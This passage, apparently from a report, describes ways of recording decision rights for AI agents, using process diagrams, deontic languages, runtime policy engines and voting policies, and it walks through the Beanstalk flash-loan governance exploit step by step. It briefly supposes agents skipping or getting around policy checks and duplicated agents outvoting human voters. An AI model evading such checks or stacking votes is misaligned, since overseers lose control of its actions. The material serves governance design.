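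The council could make one part of that judgement visible again by adding the model's version as an input. Rows 1 to 3 would apply only to the version that somebody had approved, and a fourth row would send claims scored by any other version to a caseworker without a recommendation. As long as the software reports its version correctly, an unapproved update could then no longer select claimants unnoticed, but the table would still not explain individual scores.

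### Putting AI agents in the process diagram

An agent built on a large language model fits this scheme less well, because it may give different answers to the same claim. In *Towards Modeling Human-Agentic Collaborative Workflows*, Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot (2024) extended standard BPMN because it had no way to mark a lane as an agent's or to state how reliable the agent was, and because modellers had to use free-text notes to describe how several agents reached a joint answer.

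In their version, an agent's lane carries a trust score from 0 to 100 and a role, either manager or worker. A task can require the agent itself, another agent or a human to review the agent's answer. Where the work splits between agents, a marker on the gateway shows whether they vote, debate, compete or act according to their roles. Where the work joins again, a second marker shows how the process selects a result. The options include a majority vote, a choice by the manager agent, a combination of the workers' outputs, and the fastest answer.

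Their example is a process for fixing software bugs. A user reports a bug, and a reviewer agent checks that the report is valid and then reviews its own assessment. Two coding agents independently propose fixes. The reviewer agent, as manager, chooses between the fixes, considering the coding agents' trust scores if they disagree. A human maintainer then reviews the chosen fix.

The joining gateway is the most useful part of the extension for recording decision rights, because it shows the selection rule. If the council replaced its scoring model with three competing agents and the gateway carried the marker for "fastest", an auditor could see that the caseworker received the fastest agent's recommendation.

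The trust scores are harder to use. Ait and colleagues suggest that a score could come from the underlying language model or the agent's setup, but they don't say how to measure it or how it should affect a vote. Suppose two agents with scores of 60 vote to suspend a payment and a third with a score of 90 votes to continue it, so the majority is for suspension. Assume that the scores are probabilities of being right, that the agents err independently, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. The chance of these votes is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if suspension is correct, and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if it is not. The outvoted agent is therefore four times as likely to be right as the majority. The diagram would show the scores and the majority rule, but not the conflict between them.

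Like Neam's orchestrator, a manager agent holds a decision right within the workflow, but the extension has no element for the person accountable for the agent's choices or for whoever set the trust scores. Ait and colleagues planned to add a more detailed language for the rules at the joining gateways and a way to carry uncertainty from one task to the next. The rule language became a separate line of work on governance.

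Later papers take other approaches. *BPMN4CAI* (2026) adds symbols for conversational AI, including an "AI Decision Gateway" and a "Human Escalation Event". The council could use the second to mark where a chatbot must hand a claimant over to a caseworker. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses BPMN to model the work and separate software to run the agents. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) replaces BPMN with a language designed for software development, in which the infrastructure enforces the limits on what an agent may do. According to the paper, this language and the extension by Ait and colleagues will probably coexist, since an extension works with the process tools that organisations already own, while a new language suits teams starting from scratch.

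The evidence that people read these diagrams correctly is weaker than the case for drawing them. *BPMN4CAI* claims significant advantages over traditional models based on a worked example about insurance advice, which shows that such a process can be drawn. Ait and colleagues built a working editor and announced an empirical evaluation, including an assessment against published principles for visual notations, such as whether each concept has its own symbol. A test with caseworkers would instead have to check whether they understand the diagrams, for example whether they realise that the letters "r-l" beneath a diamond mean that a program has picked the winner.

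## How can permissions, duties and delegation be written for software to check?

A process diagram shows who acts next, and a decision table shows where a claim goes. Neither shows what the caseworker may or must do when the claim reaches her, or what her decision changes for everyone else. Some languages write those relations down directly, starting from three ideas:

- an *obligation*, or duty, requires someone to do something;
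- a *permission* allows someone to do it;
- a *prohibition* forbids it.

Logicians often define permission and prohibition in terms of obligation. If O(*x*) means that *x* is obligatory, then *x* is forbidden when O(not *x*) is true and permitted when O(not *x*) is false. Under this definition, people may do anything the rules do not forbid. That is a permissive default for software that can stop someone's income, so many systems do the opposite and refuse any action that nobody has expressly permitted.

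### A decision right is a power

Describing a decision right requires the concept of a *power* as well as permission. Early in the twentieth century, the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld described a power as the ability to change what people may or must do. *Automating Compliance in Government Organisations using eFLINT* (2024) defines it as the ability to give actors permissions or duties, or take these away. Signing a purchase agreement, for example, creates a duty to pay.

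The caseworker's decision on a £300 payment works in the same way. Before she decides, the council's payments staff must pay the claimant, but if she suspends the payment, they must not pay. Her decision right therefore changes other people's duties, whereas a permission would mean only that she does nothing wrong by deciding.

Formally, let *N* be the set of permissions and duties in force at a given time. A permission is a member of *N*. A power is a rule under which a certain act by a certain person replaces *N* with a new set *N*′. A program that stores only *N* can work out whether the caseworker may suspend a payment, but not how permissions and duties would change if she did.

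Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025) point out in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* that someone can hold a power without permission to use it. Suppose the head of benefits tells caseworkers not to suspend payments to anyone in hospital, but leaves their decisions on payments below £500 final. If a caseworker suspends a hospital patient's payment below that limit, she breaks the instruction, but the money still stops until somebody reverses her decision. Conversely, she may propose a £700 suspension, but her proposal doesn't change anyone's duty to pay. A program that treated permission and power as the same thing would get both cases wrong.

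Hohfeld also paired each position with one held by someone else. When one person has a duty, another has a claim, and when one person has a power, another has a liability. "Liability" here means that someone else can change one's position, not that one can be sued. The claimant has a liability because the caseworker can suspend her payments.

These pairs are built into eFLINT, the language that van Binsbergen and colleagues designed for writing laws, contracts and policies in a form a program can run. Every duty in it has a holder and a claimant. In a small example from *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025), an act creates a duty for Chloe to help Bob, which makes Chloe the holder and Bob the claimant. The council could write in the same form:

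`duty-to-explain(HeadOfBenefits, AuditCommittee)`

This line records the forum, which had no cell in the responsibility matrix. If the committee can also impose consequences, such as ordering a review of the service, it has a power, and the head of benefits has the matching liability. Bovens's definition of accountability therefore translates into a duty and a power, although someone still has to decide what counts as an adequate explanation.

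### Permits, burdens and embargoes

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Open distributed processing — Reference model — Enterprise language* (2015) is an international standard that provides a vocabulary for writing such relations into the design of computer systems. It covers systems that run across many machines and often several organisations. One stated reason for its emphasis on chains of responsibility is that cloud services made it necessary to specify who must, may and must not do what, and who is accountable. The standard defines concepts but does not prescribe a notation.

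Milosevic and Dejanović (2024), in *Enterprise Design, Operations and Computing with AI Agents*, built a domain-specific language (a small computer language for one kind of subject) on these concepts. It treats each duty, permission or prohibition as a token that a person or program can hold, an idea they trace to Linington, Miyazaki and Vallecillo (2012), in *Obligations and Delegation in the ODP Enterprise Language*. A *permit* allows its holder to do something, a *burden* requires it, and an *embargo* forbids it. Tokens can pass from one holder to another, so software can track who holds each duty.

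Some actions change who holds which tokens. The standard calls them speech acts, and performing one is how a person exercises a power. Two of them matter most for decision rights:

- *Authorisation* declares that nobody shall prevent a certain behaviour. The authoriser issues a permit for it and takes on a burden to facilitate it.
- *Delegation* assigns something, such as an authorisation or a task, to another person or program. The delegator is the principal, and the one who receives it is the agent.

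A principal stays responsible for what its agent does. The agent may delegate further only with the principal's authorisation, and the party at the start of the chain of delegation is the root of accountability. A *party* is a person, or another entity that people treat as having some of a person's rights, powers and duties, such as a company or a government. Software that does not meet this definition can hold tokens and act as an agent, but it cannot be the root.

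### Consent to read a health record

The example that Milosevic and Dejanović work through concerns a patient's consent to the use of her medical data. It begins with a general contract between a *grantee*, who wants data, and a *grantor*, whose data it is. In plain words, its lines run as follows:

1. The purpose of the contract is to support people's preferences about privacy.
2. The grantee may request consent. Doing so produces an event that carries the details of the request.
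3. The grantor may review a request, but only after that event has occurred.
4. The grantor may then authorise access if she has reviewed the request and is over the legal age.
5. Her authorisation creates a permit for the grantee, which lasts for a set period.
6. It places a burden on the grantee to respect her privacy, starting from a trigger event and ending after another set period.
7. It places a burden on a consent authority to store the consent record. Storing the record discharges this burden.
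8. The grantor may declare that she withdraws her consent.

A second piece of code applies the contract to health care. The clinician is the grantee and the patient is the grantor. The code renames the permit `AccessEHR`, for access to an electronic health record, and limits the trigger in line 6 to either a medical observation or an emergency arrival.

In the last piece, the clinician delegates the `AccessEHR` permit to `RecommenderService`, a program that supports clinical decisions. The condition in square brackets allows this only if the patient's recorded preferences allow sharing with third parties. The program is then the clinician's agent until the interaction ends. The clinician can revoke the permit at any time and remains responsible for what the program does with the record. The patient is not the root of this chain of delegation, because she allowed the clinician to read the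 record but did not appoint an agent.

The example specifies a lot in a few lines, but it also leaves things out. Software can observe that the consent authority has stored a record, but the privacy burden ends when its time runs out, and that line does not test whether the clinician respected anyone's privacy. The clinician delegates her permit without the privacy burden, so the recommender may read the record but has no recorded duty of its own to protect it. According to the accompanying explanation, withdrawal notifies the parties and their agents, but the body of the withdrawal action is empty, so the printed code does not cancel the clinician's permit or the copy she passed on.

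### When the holder is a language model

Milosevic and Dejanović connected their language to crewAI, a framework for teams of agents built on large language models, and they acknowledge difficulties. The agents have no built-in information about the tokens, so the pair gave them a tool for looking up and handling their tokens, while a separate program tracks who holds them. An agent that never calls the tool will not be informed of any embargo it holds.

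Because language models also behave unpredictably, the pair suggested starting with a pessimistic strategy, which checks an action before it happens. An optimistic strategy lets the agent act and looks for violations afterwards, which requires sophisticated monitoring and perhaps human oversight. Duties are especially hard to monitor. A forbidden payment leaves an entry in a log, but an unsent letter doesn't, so the monitoring program needs a record that the letter was due.

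Holders also have a reason to keep permits, but not burdens or embargoes. A permit is like a football ticket, which the buyer looks after because she has to show it at the gate. A burden or an embargo is more like a traffic ticket, which the driver would be glad to lose. Milosevic and Dejanović conclude that permits can stay with their holders, but burdens and embargoes should be kept in a central store where others can look them up. This also makes sense for the benefits office, because if each agent kept its own list of prohibitions, a fault in one agent could erase the evidence of its prohibitions.

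Their work shows that the language can express a consent scheme and that a program can run the result. They left a full evaluation with users for later, so it is not yet known whether doctors or lawyers would write such contracts correctly.

### The benefits office in tokens

The same tokens can describe the council's staff and software. In this example, the council has now given a payments officer the job of entering suspensions.

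| Holder | Permit | Burden | Embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Read and score claims | Send each claim scoring 0.8 or more to a caseworker | Approve a suspension |
| Caseworker | Read the claimant's file | Decide on each recommendation | Suspend £500 a month or more alone |
| Team manager | Read the file and the proposal | Answer each proposal | Approve her own proposal |

The table still lacks the decision rights themselves. The manager's right is a power, so it has to appear as an action that creates tokens for other people. In a sketch modelled on the consent contract, it could look like this:

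```
role teamManager {
  authorize approve_suspension(s: Suspension)
    [suspension_proposed(s) && s.monthly_amount >= 500]
  {
    permit stop_payment(s) on paymentsOfficer
    burden stop_payment(s) on paymentsOfficer
      discharged by payment_stopped(s)
    burden unlock_case(s) on teamManager
      discharged by case_unlocked(s)
    burden notify_claimant(s) on caseworker
      discharged by notice_sent(s)
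  }
}
```

The manager can approve a suspension only if a caseworker has already proposed it and it stops at least £500 a month. Her approval both permits and obliges the payments officer to stop the money, because with permission alone he could choose to keep paying. She must unlock the case so that he can act, and the caseworker must tell the claimant. A RACI matrix would record all of this as a single A, for "accountable".

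Now suppose that the manager is about to go on leave and wants the software to approve the smaller of these suspensions. The delegation has two steps:

1. The council delegates the approval of large suspensions to the manager and authorises her to delegate it once more.
2. The manager delegates it to the software for suspensions from £500 up to £600 a month.

While the manager is away, the software approves a £550 suspension and the claimant complains. The software acted as the manager's agent, so she is responsible for the approval. She acted as the council's agent, so the chain ends with the council, which is a party and therefore the root. If the council had not authorised further delegation, step 2 would have passed nothing on and the approval would have no effect. A program can check whether the approval has effect by following the chain upwards and confirming that each principal held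 what it passed on and was free to pass it on.

That check would also find a conflict, because the software still holds an embargo on approving suspensions. Somebody has to write down whether the embargo or the delegation prevails, and decide what happens to the software's authority if the council dismisses the manager during her leave. A separate problem with such chains is whether rights can reach holders nobody intended.

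The analytics unit and the supplier do not appear in the trace because neither delegated an approval to the software, although between them they determined which claims it would recommend for suspension. Tracing delegation identifies only the people who passed authority on, so it misses those who influenced how the software used that authority.

### What an account can do and what its holder can promise

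Most organisations already have a system that resembles these tokens. Role-based access control gives each account a role, such as "caseworker", and each role a list of permitted operations. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write it as a function. For an agent *A* that proposes an action of type *τ*,

- the result is 0, meaning no violation, if *τ* is in Allowed(*A*);
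- otherwise the result is 1, and the system refuses the action.

The function typically doesn't check what the agent did earlier or what the action contains. An agent with permission to read a database and send email can therefore email the database's contents to anyone.

Authority concerns what the holder can commit the organisation to. Suppose the council gives a chatbot an email account, and the chatbot emails a claimant a promise of £2,000 in back payments. The access system correctly allows the message, because the chatbot may send email. In the Enterprise Language, the message would be an attempted *commitment*, an action that places a burden on someone, here the council's burden to pay. The burden exists only if someone gave the chatbot the power to make such promises, and the list of permitted operations does not record that.

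The council can still use its access system to enforce the £500 limit, but the designer first has to know the limits of the caseworker's authority. An access list is a poor guide to decision rights that nobody has settled.

### Rules that apply while an agent is running

An AI agent widens the gap between what software can access and what it is authorised to do, because the agent chooses its own next step and no one can list its actions in advance. Three proposals from 2026 place a separate program between the agent and the systems it uses. The program intercepts each action and applies fixed rules to it, so a misleading document that changes the model's behaviour does not change the rules.

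The work of Kaptein and colleagues is one of these. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called AgenticRei. "Deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) describe a policy language from their company, SuperAgentX AI.

| Proposal | What the rules can express besides allow and deny | Software | Reported measurements |
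|---|---|---|---|
| Kaptein and colleagues | Conditions on everything the agent has done so far, with a score from 0 to 1 | A commercial engine, still in development | None |
| Joshi and colleagues | Duties that follow from a permitted act, waivers, priorities between rules | Prototype with simulated credential checks | Under 10 milliseconds per decision on one machine |
| Raghav and colleagues | A pause for human approval, and follow-up tasks such as removing personal data | Prototype | 9 of 9 rule tests passed, median under 3.2 milliseconds with up to 1,000 policies, 94.1% accuracy on 1,400 scenarios |

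#### Duties, waivers and priorities

AgenticRei represents each proposed action as a subject, an action and a resource, and permits it only if a rule allows it. A permission can carry a duty. For example, an agent may install software on a company's machine but must then notify the head of information security. The rule names the person owed the duty, much as eFLINT names a claimant. A *dispensation* releases the agent from a duty in stated circumstances. A priority rule states which of two conflicting rules prevails, so the council could use one to settle whether the manager's delegation overrides the software's embargo. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is clearer than relying on the order in which a program reads the rules.

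Their longest example resembles the £500 limit. It forbids a payments agent from making high-value payments by itself, permits them with the treasury's approval, and adds a duty to report the payment to a regulator. But the permission, as printed, depends only on the treasury's approval and not on the size of the payment. Because the policy forbids whatever it does not expressly permit, the agent would need the treasury's approval even to pay a $20 invoice, and would then have to report the payment to the regulator unless the recipient was exempt. The example is only an illustration, and another policy could permit small payments, but the omission suggests that these rules are hard to write. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their language lacks a way to check policies for conflicts before use.

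The recent systems Progent, AgentSpec and PCAS also check each action against fixed rules outside the model, as AgenticRei does. According to Joshi and colleagues, none of the three can express duties or priorities of this kind.

#### Rules about the whole path

Kaptein and colleagues concentrate on violations that no single step reveals. Reading a claimant's medical file may be fine, and so may emailing an outside address, but doing the first and then the second may not be. Each of their policies therefore takes four inputs: the agent *A*, the path *P* of completed steps, the proposed action *s*, and a shared record Σ of what all the organisation's agents have done. Policy *j* returns a number πⱼ(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the action would violate that policy. The engine combines the results into one score,

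*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ),

and then lets the action pass, pauses it for help or approval, or blocks it. Access control is the special case in which a policy looks only at the agent and the type of action.

If ten policies each return 0.1, the combined score is *v* = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, and the engine may block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the ten risks are independent, which they are not when all ten policies react to the same outgoing email. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that large sets of policies can interact in this way. They also say that their company Kyvvu's engine treats the scores as measures of severity, because nobody has yet calibrated them against real violations.

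They distinguish *enforced* compliance, in which no action can bypass the engine, from *voluntary* compliance, in which the agent is supposed to consult the engine but can skip the call. The tool that Milosevic and Dejanović gave their crewAI agents is closer to the voluntary kind. Even an enforced check depends on the agent staying inside the environment the engine controls, and an agent that can write and run code may find a way around the check.

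#### Pausing for approval

The policy language of Raghav and colleagues has three outcomes: Allow, Deny and Approve. The name "Approve" is confusing, because it means the action must wait until a human approves it. When several policies apply, Deny takes precedence over Approve, and Approve over Allow. The council's rule for large suspensions would be an Approve policy, and the engine could record the manager's answer.

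Their evaluation included only nine rule tests. The 1,400 scenarios come from their own benchmark, and 94.1% accuracy on it means that about 83 decisions were wrong. That may be too many for a council, depending on whether the engine wrongly blocked those actions or wrongly allowed them. With 5,000 policies the median delay rose to 17.2 milliseconds, which is still short, but a component that searched text for personal data took about 2.4 seconds.

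In the prototype, a language model translates a request in ordinary English into an action and a resource before the engine evaluates it. Mistakes in this translation are a less visible risk. If the model mistook "close this claimant's complaint" for "close this claimant's claim", the engine would apply its rules correctly to the wrong action. Raghav and colleagues report one worked case of this translation and say that measuring its accuracy would need a much broader set of tests.

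#### Who answers when a rule fails?

These projects measured speed better than any other property. Speed matters because staff would soon switch off a check that delayed every action. However, it does not show whether the rules match how authority is actually divided in the organisation, or whether anybody answers for a breach.

For each decision, AgenticRei's log records the rule that applied, the issuers of any credentials, and a fingerprint of the set of rules then in force. An investigator could use these entries to find the rule that let a bad payment through, but would need a separate record of who wrote or approved that rule. Joshi and colleagues want such records because organisations often relax an agent's limits bit by bit until it has powers that nobody consciously gave it. If a limit is written as a rule, raising it means changing the rule, and an organisation can require someone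 to authorise the change. The council could treat the analytics unit's 0.8 threshold in the same way.

Kaptein and colleagues come closer to naming a person. Under one of their policies, an agent cannot start work unless its registration lists an owner, a purpose and a level of risk. But "owner" is as vague here as it is in DMN. Kaptein and colleagues also leave open how to attribute violations by an agent that another agent has delegated to. The Enterprise Language's definitions settle this by making the principal responsible for the agent. An organisation can adopt that rule quickly, but it will be fair to the principal only if she could see what her agent was doing and stop it.

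Blocking also cannot prevent omissions, however fast the software is. When a caseworker forgets to notify a claimant, there is no act to block. AgenticRei records such a duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline is missed, but it does not make the agent comply. Van Binsbergen and colleagues argue that software cannot be designed to prevent every violation, because some duties require people to act and people may reasonably disagree about what a rule means in a particular case. They want systems in which breaches can happen, become visible and lead to a penalty or compensation. For the council, that would mean letting a caseworker suspend a payment against the hospital instruction, recording that she did so, and giving someone the duty to ask her why.

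## What happens when voting rules that include AI agents are written as code?

Duties, permissions and powers describe what one person or program may do, but when several people or AI agents decide together, the record also needs a rule for turning their votes into a decision. The markers that Ait and colleagues added to BPMN could show that agents took a majority vote, but not the details of the count. *Towards Automated Governance* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and colleagues, 2025) presents a later language for specifying those details. It covers joint votes by people and AI agents, and a program counts the votes and carries out the result.

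They designed it first for open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. The maintainers, who are in charge of a project, decide which changes to accept. On GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, and accepting the change means merging it into the project's code.

### What open-source projects write down

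Ait and colleagues first repeated an earlier survey of the 25 software projects with the most stars, which users give to projects they like. They looked for a contribution workflow beyond the usual pull request, who accepts code and how, how long a review takes, and how someone becomes a contributor.

| What the project states | Share | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts code, and how | 24% | 6 |
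| How to become a contributor | 20% | 5 |
| How long a review takes | 16% | 4 |
| All four things | 8% | 2 |
| None of them | 24% | 6 |

They also report that 68% of the projects stated at least one of the four. This figure must exclude the two projects that stated all four, since 68, 24 and 8 add up to 100, so it covers the 17 that stated some but not all.

The share of projects with a partial description was only 32% in the earlier survey, but Ait and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to projects describing how to contribute, which doesn't establish who decides. If we subtract the two complete projects from each of the first three rows, only nine statements remain for the 17 partial projects, so at least eight of those projects must have described only a workflow. In 19 of the 25 projects, a would-be contributor could not find out who would accept her code.

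The 25 projects are among the world's most popular, so the percentages may not hold for smaller ones, and a project with a single maintainer has little need for a voting rule. None of the 25 wrote its policies in a formal language.

### From a policy file to a merged change

A policy in the new language is a text file made of nested blocks. It has these main parts:

- *Participants* are people or AI agents. Each can have a `vote_value`, which sets the weight of their vote. A person can also have a profile, with details such as gender, and an agent can have ratings for autonomy, explainability and confidence.
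- *Roles*, such as maintainer, group the participants.
- *Scopes* fix where a policy applies: to a whole project, an activity such as testing, or a single task.
- *Policies* set the method of deciding. The choices include a majority vote, consensus, "lazy" consensus (in which silence normally counts as agreement) and a decision by a leader.
- *Conditions* add limits such as a deadline, a minimum number of participants or the exclusion of a named person.

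The decision engine, the program that applies the file, currently works with GitHub. When someone opens a pull request, the engine finds the policies whose scope covers it and sets a deadline. As eligible people and agents review the change, the engine stores each vote with the voter's identity, the time and the reason given. At the deadline, it counts the votes and merges the change if the proposal has passed.

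The language can also combine policies, so it can record the kind of veto that the responsibility matrix had no letter for. Suppose the benefits office released each retrained model through a pull request. The office could require the data protection officer's approval as well as a majority vote among the team manager, an analyst and an AI agent that tests new versions. The officer could then block a release but could not authorize one alone.

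### Joe, Mike and Paul

Readers cannot work out the result of a vote from the paper's short sample policy. The policy has three maintainers: Joe, a person with a vote value of 0.7; Mike, an AI agent with a confidence of 0.8; and Paul, who has neither number. It excludes Paul, sets a ten-day deadline and requires 40% approval.

The policy gives Mike no vote value, so we assume the default is 1. If Mike votes for a change and Joe votes against it, Mike has 1 of the total weight of 1.7, or 59%, and the change passes on the agent's vote alone. If they swap sides, Joe has 0.7 of 1.7, or 41%, and the change still passes.

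Any bar below 50% can have this effect, even though the policy's type is "majority". It also makes the outcome depend on how the question is worded. If Joe wants the change and Mike doesn't, "Shall we merge it?" passes with 41%, but "Shall we reject it?" would also pass, with 59%.

The paper does not explain whether an agent's confidence reduces its vote, or what the 40% is a share of. Here are three ways an engine might count votes.

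| Method of counting | Only Joe in favour | Only Mike in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Mike's vote has a weight of 1 | 0.7/1.7 = 41% | 1/1.7 = 59% |
| Confidence reduces Mike's weight to 0.8 | 0.7/1.5 = 47% | 0.8/1.5 = 53% |
| Mike's weight is 1, and the total still includes a weight of 1 for Paul | 0.7/2.7 = 26% | 1/2.7 = 37% |

With a 45% threshold, Joe's vote alone would fail if Mike's weight is 1 but pass if confidence reduces that weight. At the original 40%, neither Joe nor Mike could pass a change alone if Paul's weight stayed in the total, although excluding Paul was presumably meant to remove it. If the engine counted only the votes cast, and only Joe voted within ten days, he would have 100%.

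A post about the language on the Modeling Languages blog describes another sample policy, for changes to Chinese documentation, in which Chinese speakers have extra weight and an agent's weight depends on its confidence in its results. This makes the second method more plausible for Mike, but it raises the question of who supplies the confidence figure. If the agent reports it, an agent that is confident but wrong gets more influence than one that reports low confidence. If a maintainer sets it, the maintainer is adjusting the vote and should appear in the record.

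The engine's method of counting votes is in its program, so a maintainer who reads only the policy file will not see it. In the terms used for comparing notations, the file is well formed but only partly legible. Two more lines would fix this, one giving each agent's final weight and one stating whether the 40% is a share of the votes cast or of everyone eligible to vote.

The sample also doesn't name anyone who is accountable for Mike. The paper describes ratings for an agent's autonomy and explainability, but no entry for the person or company that runs the agent.

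### What has been built and what is still a plan

Ait and colleagues wrote a grammar for the language, built the engine and translated several policies from their survey, which shows that the language can express some real rules. They do not report measuring whether the engine counts votes correctly or whether maintainers understand the policies they write.

The language's repository, BESSER-PEARL's *A DSL to define and enforce governance policies*, contains tests with valid and invalid files, and one invalid file requires a negative number of votes. A check like that would not catch the problem in the sample policy, which is a missing definition. The engine's documentation, BESSER-PEARL's *Governance Decision Engine*, lists tests that replay pull requests from Kubernetes, a large open-source project, but gives no results.

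The more informative studies are still at the planning stage. Ait and colleagues want to compare contributions to projects before and after the projects adopt an explicit policy, and to see whether the projects follow it. They also plan to test whether such rules help teams of AI agents solve harder programming problems. Other plans include a chatbot for people who don't want to learn the syntax, and uses outside software, such as in charities.

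Kubernetes itself gives AI a smaller role than the sample policy does. Several of its sub-projects are trying AI code-review tools, and the community has documented a process for bringing in new ones. But according to Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026), contributors must understand and verify any AI-generated change, and AI must never replace human judgement or responsibility. Under that policy, an agent like Mike could presumably comment on a change, but its vote could not replace a maintainer's.

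### Who may change the rules?

Programs carried out community votes before language models could take part. *PolicyKit* (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein, 2020) describes software for online communities on platforms such as Slack and Reddit, which normally give moderators and administrators fixed permissions. The software lets members instead write a procedure as a short Python function. For example, a community could require a random jury of three members to approve a new channel name. PolicyKit intercepts the attempt to rename the channel, collects the jury's votes and makes the change if they approve.

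PolicyKit separates everyday rules from rules for changing the rules, which are called the constitution. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that in successful communities the people affected by rules can help change them. A new community starts with one constitutional rule, which requires a majority vote for changes. The community can replace this rule too, by majority vote.

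The 2025 paper doesn't describe a separate layer of this kind. A project could keep its policy file on GitHub and require a vote on any change to it, but it would have to write that policy itself. Otherwise, whoever can edit the file could raise Mike's vote value from 1 to 3 and decide every later vote. The council's 0.8 threshold is unprotected in the same way.

PolicyKit also depends on an administrator, who must give it permission to act on the platform. An administrator who disliked a result could presumably withdraw that permission, so a vote binds the community only as long as the administrator accepts the result.

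### When the code holds the money

Some organisations try to remove the administrator by keeping their money and voting rules in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. These are called decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, cites an estimate that they hold more than $30 billion. Votes usually belong to the holders of tokens that anyone can buy. Members may discuss a proposal first, but the rules often require only the final vote on the blockchain. In some DAOs, a successful proposal then takes effect automatically.

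Beanstalk was a DAO that issued a digital currency called Bean, meant to stay at one US dollar. Members who deposited assets received voting power, called Stalk. An ordinary proposal had to wait until voting closed, but the program also had an emergency route. gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, prints the code for it. Let *t*₀ be the time of the proposal and *V*(*t*) the share of voting power in favour at time *t*. Anyone could make a valid proposal take effect at time *t* if:

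- *t* was at least 24 hours after *t*₀;
- voting was still open;
- *V*(*t*) was at least two-thirds.

The program's weakness was that it measured *V* at the moment of execution, so voting power acquired seconds earlier counted in full.

In April 2022 an attacker submitted two proposals to Beanstalk, one to transfer its funds to themselves and one to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. A day later, on 17 April, they took out flash loans of just over $1 billion. A flash loan needs no security, because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction or the whole transaction fails. The attacker exchanged the borrowed money for assets that Beanstalk accepted and deposited them. This gave them about 79% of the voting power, according to *Flash loan governance vulnerability* by the security firm Veridise. They then triggered the emergency route, received the funds and repaid the loans. All of this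 happened in one transaction, so no other member had time to react to the new majority.

Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. In *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the project's developers, Beanstalk Farms, counted about $77 million in stolen assets, excluding Beanstalk's own tokens.

### Was it theft if the rule was followed?

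Veridise found that every condition in the emergency code was true when the attacker used it. But Beanstalk Farms called the result a theft, shut off the voting system and paused the currency. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the developers promised to help bring the attacker to justice.

The opposing view is that a result should stand if it followed the code. People put money into a DAO partly because nobody can overturn its decisions. The emergency route was also public, and a post called *Governance Hacking* traces it to a section of Beanstalk's published white paper. If developers may cancel any result they consider an abuse, they hold the final decision right, and members who believed the vote was final have misunderstood the organisation they joined.

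This disagreement split the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. A thief took about $50 million from The DAO, the first DAO, and most of the Ethereum community changed the blockchain's history to recover the money. Feichtinger and colleagues describe that change as controversial, and the original version still runs as Ethereum Classic.

The argument from code is right that the Beanstalk vote took effect, but it conflates the power to act with permission to act. The attacker had the power, as does a caseworker who suspends a hospital patient's payment against instructions. The emergency code didn't specify who was allowed to use that power or for what purpose, so it can't show that the attacker had permission.

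The two-thirds threshold also had a purpose, presumably to show that most of the people who would bear the consequences of a change wanted it. A borrower who holds the votes for only one transaction bears almost none of those consequences. The opposing view still has some force against the developers, because they could pause the system. The voting conditions did not mention this power, and a full record of Beanstalk's decision rights would have listed it.

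### Repairing the rule

The Paypers reported that Beanstalk's project leads admitted their way of measuring votes could not withstand flash loans. In June 2022 Beanstalk Farms (2022) published a new procedure, which counts votes by how much Stalk each member owned at the time of the proposal. In the notation above, the weights now come from *t*₀ instead of *t*. Unlike Joe and Mike's policy, the rules on Goverland also state what the percentages are a share of. A proposal needs more than half of all outstanding Stalk in favor, or more than two-thirds to pass early, so voting against it has the same effect as not voting.

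The program no longer carries out the result of a vote by itself. A group of people must sign the transaction, and they must follow the vote unless a flash loan or another governance attack has compromised the distribution of Stalk. This exception protects members from another theft, but it also gives the signers a new decision right, because they must judge what counts as an attack and no program can check that.

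That judgement can be difficult when someone buys tokens to gain voting power. In November 2023 someone bought enough tokens in Indexed Finance, a largely abandoned DAO, to propose taking control of its remaining assets. Members narrowly voted the proposal down. Six days later another buyer tried the same thing with more tokens, and the members did not have enough votes to stop it. Their only defence was a proposal they had made earlier, which would have locked the assets away for ever. The two sides negotiated, and the buyer withdrew for about $10,000.

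Measuring voting power when the proposal was made would not have prevented this, because a buyer can buy the tokens before making a proposal. These buyers paid for their votes and risked losing money if the price fell, much as a company's shareholders do. Calling them thieves requires a view about what the votes were for, and the voting rule didn't specify their purpose.

Checking the code more carefully would help in only some of these cases. Feichtinger and colleagues examined 28 real incidents and found that most exploited human or economic weaknesses, such as cheap votes, while security audits looked mainly for programming errors. Beanstalk had an audit, but the auditor said the code in use differed from the code it had examined. The developers disputed this.

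### Copies and delegates

Votes by AI agents are open to a similar attack that needs no loan. Suppose the team manager, an analyst and the supplier's testing agent each have a weight of 1 in the council's vote on a retrained model, so the agent has a third of the total. If the supplier registers two more copies of the agent before the count, the three agents have 60% of the total and can outvote both humans. The copies are also likely to share mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence that the model is safe.

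Blockchain designers call this the problem of *sybils*, multiple accounts that one person controls. DAOs try to avoid it by attaching votes to tokens instead of accounts. The council knows who its suppliers are, so it can use a simpler remedy. It could fix the list of voters when a proposal opens, as Beanstalk now does with holdings, and cap the combined voting weight of all agents that one company runs.

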